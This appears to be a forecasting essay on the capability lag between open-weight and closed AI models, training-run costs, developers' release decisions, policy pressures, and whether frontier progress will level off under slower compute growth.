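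If Mozilla's trend lines continued, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones after about 11 months and then overtake them. The length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which is a lead of 0.8 doublings, and open-weight models reduce that lead by about 0.075 doublings a month. The 11-month estimate is very sensitive to small errors in either doubling time. If the open-weight figure were 5 months instead of 3.9, catching up would take almost four years.

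One such extrapolation has already reached its target date. In about June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously and repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks from the same company. The average lag across these benchmarks stayed almost flat over the whole period, at just under five months. In coding, the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

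The zero-lag forecast was wrong. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index, which Dborin had extrapolated, it trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Closed models had also kept improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

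The flat average was a better guide than the single falling line, although the three-month lag was shorter than the five-month average. The falling line does not level off at zero, so extending it would soon have put open-weight models years ahead. By the formula above, open-weight developers can eliminate the lag only by matching the leaders' compute or making up the whole difference with better methods. Copying and distillation become less useful as the lag shrinks, because a follower can learn only from models that already exist.

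## Forecasting whether rising costs will end open releases

Copying and distillation help open-weight developers follow the leaders, but these developers still need more compute each year, and the largest training runs keep getting more expensive. There are three possible outcomes. Developers could stop releasing models near the frontier, leaving only small or outdated ones to download. They could keep releasing strong models that fall further behind the closed ones. Or they could stay about six months behind, as they are now. The first outcome would require a decision by developers or governments. Which of the other two happens depends mostly on how fast open-weight developers can increase their spending.

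### What a training run costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they were released. The estimates covered electricity and the value that chips, servers and networking equipment lost during the final training run. This cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive model, at $40 million. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

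The trend seems to have held at least until mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Assuming the chip speed, utilisation and rental prices used earlier for GPT-4.5, the run took roughly 350 million chip-hours and cost $520 million to $1.0 billion. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as those from their own method, so the figure to compare with their trend is $260–520 million. The trend predicts about $300 million for that date.

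The table applies the same prices and utilisation to other models.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $520 million to $1.0 billion |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | $400–790 million |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $70–140 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $40–80 million |
| Kimi K3 | Open | about 1.6 × 10²⁵ (a guess) | $17–34 million |
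| Amazon Ergo | Open | about 1 × 10²⁵ (a guess) | $10–21 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $10–20 million |

Two of the compute figures are guesses based on the models' sizes. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. The guess for K3 assumes that it uses 3.2% of its parameters for each token, as Kimi K2.5 does, and that Moonshot again trained on about 30 trillion tokens. Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, according to *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026). The guess for Ergo also assumes 30 trillion training tokens. Heavy reinforcement learning would raise both compute figures.

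The estimates for closed models could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Even so, a leading open-weight run seems to cost tens of millions of dollars, while the largest closed runs seem to cost hundreds of millions. The most expensive models aren't always the most capable. By this method, GPT-5 cost about a sixth as much as GPT-4.5 but scores 12 ECI points higher.

A developer also has to pay for experiments and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the total compute used to develop each of four models was 1.2–4 times that of its final training run. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost, and staff pay, including equity, made up most of the rest. At these proportions, a $20 million final run would mean a total development cost of $40–170 million. The upper half of that range is more likely today, since MiniMax and Zhipu use more compute on experiments than on final runs.

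Buying the hardware costs far more than using it for one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4 cluster cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run. A company that can rent chips avoids this expense, but a Chinese company may have trouble renting enough because of American export controls.

### What a steady lag requires

The lag formula implies that open-weight developers can stay a fixed time behind the frontier only if their compute grows as fast as the frontier's. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $20 million today would cost $48 million next year, $115 million the year after and about $660 million in four years. Amazon or Alibaba could pay that, but a start-up would need large revenue or very patient investors.

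Suppose instead that open-weight developers stop increasing their compute while the frontier's grows fourfold a year. If both groups share the same methods and the same slope, the gap widens each year by

slope × log₁₀(frontier growth / open-weight growth)

At a slope of 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap widens by 15 × log₁₀(4), or about 9 points, a year. The table gives the yearly widening for other slopes and growth rates.

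| Yearly growth of open-weight compute | Slope of 15 | Slope of 12 | Slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Twofold | 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Threefold | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourfold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A slope of 15 is fairly steep, since the median within the open-weight families compared earlier was 12 and some recent families were near 4. A fixed dollar budget would also do slightly better than the first row shows, because chips improve. Cottier and colleagues assume that a dollar buys about 38% more computation each year. At that rate, the gap would widen by 7 points instead of 9.

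The ECI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so a gap that widens by 9 points a year adds almost eight months to the lag every year. Starting from the average of 8 points in early 2026, the gap would reach 35 points after three years, or two and a half years of frontier progress. Open-weight models would still improve by about 5 points a year through better methods, so most of their users might not notice the widening gap unless they also used closed models.

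This forecast would have been badly wrong if made in July 2024, when Meta had just released Llama 3.1 405B. For almost two years afterwards, the leading open-weight models with known training compute used less than Llama did. Kimi K2.5 used about a sixth as much and DeepSeek V4 Pro about a quarter. Yet the average capability gap between open and closed models hardly changed. Epoch AI put it at about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in May 2026.

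The gap didn't widen, for two reasons. Reasoning methods raised scores in both groups without much more training compute, and open-weight developers copied them within months. The compute used to train the best closed models also grew slowly, only about threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The 9-point figure therefore applies if compute again drives most frontier progress, as Mertens and colleagues at MIT found it did up to early 2025, and if open-weight developers can't pay for more of it.

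### The decision to release

By the time a developer decides whether to publish a trained model's weights, it has already spent the money to develop it. Let C be the cost of development, E the profit from selling access as the only supplier, H the profit from hosting the model when others can host it too, and B the value of a release's other benefits. Keeping the model closed earns E − C, and releasing it earns H + B − C. The developer should release the model if H + B is greater than E, and should train it in the first place only if the larger of E and H + B exceeds C.

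A developer pays the same training cost whether it releases a model openly or keeps it closed, so the cost alone doesn't favor either choice. By itself, a higher cost can only stop the developer from training the model at all. For a developer to switch from open to closed, exclusive sales must grow by more than the benefits of release. Training cost and exclusive sales are connected in practice, because a more expensive model is usually more capable and can sell for a higher price. The table shows four cases with invented amounts in millions of dollars.

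| Case | C | E | H | B | Profit if closed | Profit if open | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, far from the frontier | 20 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | Release |
| Higher cost, same income | 100 | 60 | 30 | 40 | −40 | −30 | Don't train |
| Higher cost, near the frontier | 100 | 150 | 50 | 40 | 50 | −10 | Keep closed |
| The same, but the developer also sells cloud services | 100 | 150 | 50 | 120 | 50 | 70 | Release |

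Hosting income is the least dependable benefit, because anyone who downloads the weights can compete for it. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in its assistant for guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), both companies told congressional investigators that they had paid the developers nothing.

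The market for hosting open-weight models is large. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. If a host made a profit of 10 cents per million tokens (an invented figure), that traffic would earn $4 million a day, enough to pay for a $25 million training run in about six days or a $1 billion run in 250. But the host keeps most of this money unless the licence requires a fee or the developer runs the model itself.

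Developers can also raise their prices. In August 2026, DeepSeek made output tokens 2.3 to 4.6 times as expensive, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in the list price of an open model. A rise like this can last only while other hosts are short of chips or can't run the model as cheaply.

Companies that sell something else alongside the model have a more secure reason to release it. Fried points out that Amazon can give Ergo away and still make money by running it. Amazon also designs its chips and models together so that its own cloud is an attractive place to run the models. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a faster version of Ergo runs on Amazon's new chips at 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard one. Open models help Nvidia avoid depending on a few large customers who might develop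 their own chips, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen*.

Other benefits are hard to put a price on. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in 2024 partly because outside developers would improve Meta's models. A popular model can also attract recruits and make a company's tools the standard. State support may matter most for Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that China deliberately uses open releases, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, also thinks Chinese industrial policy probably supports open releases, but warns that outsiders can't tell how financially independent the companies are.

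### What developers have chosen

Meta changed course twice in 2026. Its last open flagship, Llama 4 Maverick, scores 14 ECI points below OpenAI's o3 from the same month, so Meta gave up little by releasing it. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was only 2.6 points behind the leading closed model, and Meta kept its weights private. Meta is one of the richest companies in the industry and could have afforded to give Muse Spark away. The third row of the invented table fits this decision better, since Meta now had a model that customers would pay for.

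In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, and renamed it Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). The licence has "limited commercial terms", under which many developers, but evidently not all, can use the model for free (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). By then Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026), so the model it released openly is its second-best.

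OpenAI had done something similar in August 2025, when it released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. That model scores 140.8 on the ECI, almost the same as GPT-5 nano (141.0). GPT-5 nano was the smallest and weakest of the closed GPT-5 models that OpenAI released two days later, so the open model competed mainly with OpenAI's cheapest product.

Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5 openly, and it cited DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI. This makes sense if exclusive sales lose their value once a rival gives away a comparable model. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed is harder to explain, because Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 three weeks after Qwen 3.6 Plus and K2.6 scores 2.5 points higher. Alibaba may be counting on cloud customers who would rather buy from their existing supplier than run a model themselves.

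Amazon's decision was easier. It has a large cloud business, sells computing time on chips, and earns money from other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so it loses few exclusive sales by releasing its own models openly. Ergo is the first model from what Amazon calls a production line, which it began building about 11 months earlier. Amazon says more will follow.

Moonshot is the best test of whether a smaller company will openly release a model near the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its launch on 23 October, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and three below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot charged half as much as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5. It could have kept the model closed, but published the weights on 4 November, after 12 days as the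 sole supplier.

One possible reason is that a new leading closed model appears about every 51 days, so even a long exclusive period might not have earned Moonshot much more. The model was also cheaper to make than its size suggests. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of July's Kimi K3 with further post-training, so Moonshot didn't have to pay for a new pre-training run.

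Training costs rose throughout this period, yet some developers closed their models while others opened theirs. A developer's position relative to its rivals seems to explain these choices better than training costs. Open releases appeal most to companies that are behind or that profit from other products. This suggests that the best open models will usually trail the best closed ones, because a developer that takes the lead gains a reason to stop releasing its best model.

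### Policy that could end releases at any cost

Governments could stop open releases even if developers could afford them. The US government decided against restrictions in the summer of 2026, but in November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. They compared the models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American networks had bought because it was cheap and worked well. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

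The chairmen don't oppose open weights in general. Their first group of recommendations covers building an American alternative, because they found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. Amazon released Ergo 11 days later. If Congress followed the report, it would probably reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States and increase support for American ones, but Chinese developers could still publish weights for everyone else.

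Losing access to Chinese models would almost double the lag for American users. Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag could be even longer, because Ergo was unusually close for an American model. In an Interconnects podcast, Nathan Lambert said American open-weight models had previously been eight to nine months behind, compared with four to six for Chinese ones.

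Rules against distillation could matter more than a ban on use. The House committee believes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and it recommends penalizing illicit extraction. If distillation reduces followers' compute needs severalfold, effective enforcement would raise their training costs by a similar factor. But enforcement would be difficult because a developer can collect outputs through many customer accounts.

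Safety concerns could also end some releases. Meta says Muse Spark Open met its internal risk thresholds for release, so a more dangerous model might not qualify. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the weights. If developers have to weaken future models much more before release, open-weight models could fall behind closed ones in some skills even with equal compute.

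The Chinese government could change its mind too. The House committee says that China's "monetization phase" has begun, which implies that developers will start to charge the users they attracted with free models. They can charge for new models but not for the ones users have already downloaded. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model within a larger system could take six months, and a company that depended on such models could keep using the old ones while it switched.

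### Why the gap might widen

In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that people who rely on coding agents will always pay for the best one, because a better agent visibly increases their output. He would pay $2,000 a month himself. Closed developers can put this income into the next model. They can also design the model, its software and the hardware to work together, while an open-weight model has to work on many different systems. Lambert expects open-weight developers to eventually stop chasing the leaders and make cheap models for narrower tasks instead, possibly because they can no longer afford the growing research costs.

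Tests by Amazon (2026) support the claim that the best closed models are worth more in demanding work. Amazon used tasks from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training. On the longest tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 73% of the time, Ergo 21% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 13%. On the public coding benchmark DeepSWE, K3.1 Pro slightly outscored Fable 5.2, 78% to 75%. Amazon's choice of private tasks may favour Ergo over other open-weight models, but Amazon had no reason to exaggerate the lead of its competitors' closed models. Buyers who need an agent to work alone for hours have good reason to pay more for a closed model.

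Epoch AI gives reasons to expect a larger difference in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together. American companies are now building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips, while Chinese companies face export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The leading companies can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research. Epoch considers this advantage modest so far but likely to grow.

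Closed developers could also make it harder for open developers to keep up. Lambert expects closed developers to offer their best models through APIs later than in their own products, partly to prevent distillation. Open developers would then wait longer for the outputs they train on, which would add directly to their lag.

### Why open-weight models might keep pace

Open releases near the frontier can continue as long as one capable developer is willing to make them. Suppose that six companies could each release such a model and that each has a 70% chance of stopping within a few years. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all six would stop would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The real chance is higher, because a new law or a funding crisis could affect several of them at once. But open releases would end completely only if companies with very different interests, such as Moonshot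 and Amazon, all decided to stop.

Followers also avoid part of the leaders' costs. Artzi argues that closed developers pay for the expensive exploration and that, if the accusations of distillation are true, open models largely benefit without paying for it. This lets an open-weight developer survive on less revenue, though it still needs growing amounts of compute. Cloutier and colleagues consider whether competition from open models could make models a commodity and destroy closed developers' profit margins. Closed developers would then have less money for the next training run, and progress at the frontier would slow.

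Growth in frontier spending may slow anyway. Mantell and Stewart report that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release and mid-2026, or grew about 1.5-fold a year. The cost of the largest training run can't grow 2.4-fold a year for long if the spending that pays for it grows much more slowly. If that cost grew 1.5-fold a year, an open-weight developer could keep the same lag for four years by raising its spending on a training run from $20 million to about $110 million, instead of the $660 million required at 2.4-fold growth.

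Open models could also gain new sources of funding. In another Interconnects post, Lambert expects governments and other institutions to support open models because they want to avoid depending on a few companies for powerful AI. He also thinks the open-model economy will eventually be worth more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic, with the income shared among many companies. That income would pay for many useful models, but perhaps no single company would receive enough to pay for a very large training run.

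A complete stop in the next two or three years therefore looks unlikely. At least a dozen companies can still afford open-weight training runs, and several of them have reasons to release models that don't depend on selling access. A change in who makes the leading open-weight models is more likely. If the cost of keeping up reaches hundreds of millions of dollars, start-ups will struggle, and large companies with cloud or chip businesses will take over. So far these companies have released models about six months or more behind the frontier, and Meta keeps a better one for itself. The lag seems somewhat more likely to grow gradually, from about six months towards nine or twelve, than to stay the same.

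### Signs to watch

- **The exclusive period.** Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights. If developers extend this to several months, the lag will grow by the same amount even if their models are as good as before.
- **New pre-training runs.** A developer that can't afford a larger base model can keep improving an old one for a while. If the leading open-weight developers go more than a year without a larger base model, their budgets have probably stopped growing.
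- **The gap in ECI points.** It grew by about one point between Epoch's two measurements. Growth of 7 to 9 points a year would match a frozen budget.
- **The models that companies keep back.** The difference between Muse Wonder and Meta's next open release will show how far behind Meta is willing to let its open models fall.
- **Licences and prices.** Fees for large commercial users would help pay for the next run. Repeated price increases would suggest that hosting income isn't covering costs.
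- **Releases by cloud and chip companies.** Amazon has promised more models. A successor to Ergo that was less than six months behind would weaken the case for a growing lag. Nvidia's plans are less certain since Jensen Huang, its chief executive and a strong supporter of open models, resigned in November 2026.
- **The scope of new laws.** Restrictions on Chinese models alone would leave American releases in place, whereas a capability limit on all published weights could end releases near the frontier however cheap training became.

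## Forecasting whether frontier models will level off

Rising costs could eventually stop closed developers from increasing their compute too, and the frontier might then level off. People use "plateau" to mean three things: scores stop rising because a test has no harder questions left, capability rises less with each tenfold increase in compute, or developers stop increasing their compute.

### Three kinds of plateau

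| What has levelled off | What the chart looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The score on one test | New models bunch together just below 100%, however much compute they used | Give the same models a harder test |
| The slope | New models are further to the right but hardly any higher | Compare models of one generation on an index with no ceiling |
| Spending on compute | New models stop moving to the right, though better methods may still move them up | Track the largest training runs each year |

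OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored at or near the maximum on several tests. *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A test that is very hard for one generation of models can therefore be useless for measuring the next, although OpenAI ran Astra with slightly different software settings.

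The same release looks like a plateau on some tests and a large improvement on others. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the score rose from 94.6% to 96.0%, a gain of 0.3 in log-odds. On Terminal-Bench Science, it rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, a gain of 1.8 in log-odds.

Averaged indexes can hide progress too. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Astra leads Sol by 0.3 points, 61.2 to 60.9. Six days after the release, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a lead of 6 points. That lead evidently comes from a harder version of the index, since Claude Fable 5.1 scores 53 on it and 65.7 on version 4.1.1. An analyst who saw only version 4.1.1 might have concluded that Astra was hardly an improvement.

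There is less evidence on whether the slope is falling. Mertens and colleagues found a flatter slope at high compute, but errors in the compute estimates for large closed models could have caused that.

### What steady progress costs

If the slope stays at the earlier median, each tenfold increase in compute will add 12 ECI points. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it will increase tenfold every 17 months. Chips also improve, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year as it did the year before, and a training run with ten times the compute costs about 6.2 times as much 17 months later. A developer that spends $500 million on a training run today would need to spend $3.1 billion on a run to gain 12 points, $19 billion to gain 24 and $118 billion to gain 36. It would reach the $118 billion run in a little over four years.

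Suppose the growth rate of training compute halves on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold to √5-fold, or about 2.2-fold, a year. Over the same four years or so, extra compute would add 18 points instead of 36, but the last run would cost $3.7 billion instead of $118 billion, a saving of 97%. A gradual slowdown therefore seems more likely than a sudden stop, because a developer that can't afford the old pace can still afford a slower one for years.

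### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 outscores GPT-4.5 despite a much smaller training run, which Epoch AI attributes to reinforcement learning and other training done after pre-training. In Epoch's illustrative example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training. With the methods behind reasoning models, the developer can get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, though the developer also has to pay for more experiments.

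OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training data to do so on such a large model while competitors were catching up. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

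On the chart, GPT-5 is above and to the left of GPT-4.5, so a line through them slopes downwards. OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute and used that first, so the slope is not evidence that more compute had stopped helping.

Developers couldn't keep getting these gains with little extra compute, because reinforcement learning was becoming a large part of total training compute. Tripling reinforcement learning compute raises the total by about 2% when it makes up 1% of the total, but doubles the total when it makes up half. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that a shortage of good training text or of suitable problems for reinforcement learning might prevent this.

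The prediction was right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast as the H100s that OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the training run used. If the run lasted 122 days at 40% utilisation, as assumed earlier for GPT-4.5, the hardware method gives about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is almost three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 and 16 times its estimate for GPT-5. Even a 44-day run at the same utilisation would have matched the GPT-4.5 estimate.

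The growth rate implied by this estimate depends on which earlier model is the baseline. OpenAI's compute grew about twofold a year from GPT-4.5 to Astra, far below the fivefold trend, but about 13-fold a year from GPT-5 to Astra. The comparison with GPT-4.5 is the better guide to OpenAI's largest runs, because GPT-5 was unusually small. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's chief executive at the time said that 400,000 chips would follow. A run four times as large would add about 7 ECI points at a slope of 12, before counting any improvement in methods.

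### Compute spent while answering

Capability can also rise without any more training, if a model works longer on each question or tries it several times. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes a common pattern for repeated attempts, in which the success rate p depends on the number of attempts k:

log(p) = a × k^b

Both a and b are negative. With the invented values a = −1.6 and b = −0.5, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 45% with four attempts, 67% with 16 and 82% with 64, though the user still needs a way to recognise the right answer. All four results come from the same model, so they line up vertically on the chart.

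This helps explain how capability can rise while pre-training compute stays flat, but it has limits. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* reports that using more compute to answer questions brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizons. The developer also has to pay for longer answers every time a user asks a question, whereas it pays for training once.

There may not be enough chips for both longer answers and more users. Mantell and Stewart report estimates that the number of tokens the world can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts more recent growth in capacity for running AI agents slightly higher, at 4.6-fold in a year, though raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

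### The frontier in late 2026

Overall capability showed no sign of a plateau by the end of 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ECI score fixed at 150, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. That is a gain of about 19 points a year, compared with the trend of 14. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Data* describes an earlier acceleration at the frontier, which Epoch reported in April 2026, from about 8.2 points a year before early 2024 to 15.5 points a year since.

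Some of the 13 points gained since June 2026 may come from a change Epoch made in early November to how it calculates the index. ProPakistani reported that the record in June was 161, held by Claude Fable 5. But even that record was a gain of 11 points over GPT-5 in ten months, which is close to the long-run trend.

Results on problems without a maximum score also improved. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped reduce that bound to 186. Models also have plenty of room to improve at ordinary work. None of the six models tested on Epoch's office tasks, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

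### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. More compute helps in two ways in their model. It pays for larger training runs, and it pays for the experiments that lead to better methods. If both uses grow at the same rate, then

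growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here e measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, r measures how strongly methods respond to experiments, and growth rates are logarithmic. The researchers estimate e at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They take r to be about 0.95. These values imply that the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. This is close to OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate.

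In this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. The horizon had been doubling every seven months, so it would then double every 14. If research staff kept growing, the horizon's growth would fall slightly less, by about 45%.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, agents that succeed half the time on month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress happens at the slower pace. For example, if growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 is a year late and one due in 2032 is four years late.

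The evidence for a constant response to compute comes from only two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how the developers had divided their compute between model size and data. But the researchers calculated many of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them, and the line flattened slightly at the top. When they allowed for that bend, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. A modest fall in the slope could therefore matter as much as the slowdown in compute.

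The forecast also assumes that experiments, not ideas or labour, limit how fast methods improve, which rules out AI systems speeding up AI research without many more chips. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) is less pessimistic. It predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat, but that more work on algorithms will make up for part of this. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would let AI complete month-long tasks sooner. Axios reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model to have other models significantly help supervise its training, so some of this automation has begun.

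GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, but this doesn't contradict the forecast, because Whitfill and colleagues count all the compute a company uses for research and training. By that measure OpenAI was still growing fast, with its projected spending rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Limits on money, power and chips

The table shows how fast the ECI frontier would rise at several rates of compute growth, again assuming a slope of 12. The last column adds 5.7 points a year for methods that improve threefold annually.

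| Yearly growth of frontier compute | What currently grows at this rate | Points a year from compute | Points a year including better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The largest training runs since 2020 | 8.4 | 14.1 |
| 3.3-fold | Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| 2.6-fold | Total AI computing capacity | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| 2.2-fold | Nothing listed here; this is half the trend | 4.2 | 9.9 |
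| None | | 0 | 5.7 |

The first row matches the actual trend of 14 points a year, but partly by coincidence, since compute for the most capable models has often grown more slowly than fivefold. The last row is probably too high. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, methods would still improve if compute stopped growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Training compute can't grow faster than data-centre capacity forever. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is the rate of 3.3-fold a year in the table. Developers have made up some of the difference by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI warns that total growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could respond by building data centres faster or by spreading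 a run across several sites.

Power capacity is growing more slowly still. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity can grow faster than this only while each new generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

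The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI projected in June that this spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would force them to use savings, borrow or find investors. Even so, Epoch's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studies Anthropic's plans and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

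Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so these developers have room to expand their share. Once they can't expand it further, their growth would depend on total chip production. With capital spending already near $1 trillion a year, much faster production would require dramatic changes in the economy. Slower growth in frontier compute after 2027 therefore looks more likely than not, but none of these limits implies that growth will stop completely.

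### Whether small budgets catch up anyway

Followers might catch up even if the frontier's compute keeps growing. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models with small, fixed budgets ("meek" models) will approach the performance of the best ones. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, follows

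L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of training removes. The $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start. The table applies the formula.

| Years | Ratio of spending | Small developer's loss above the floor | Large developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
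| 20 | about 110 billion | 0.0123 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

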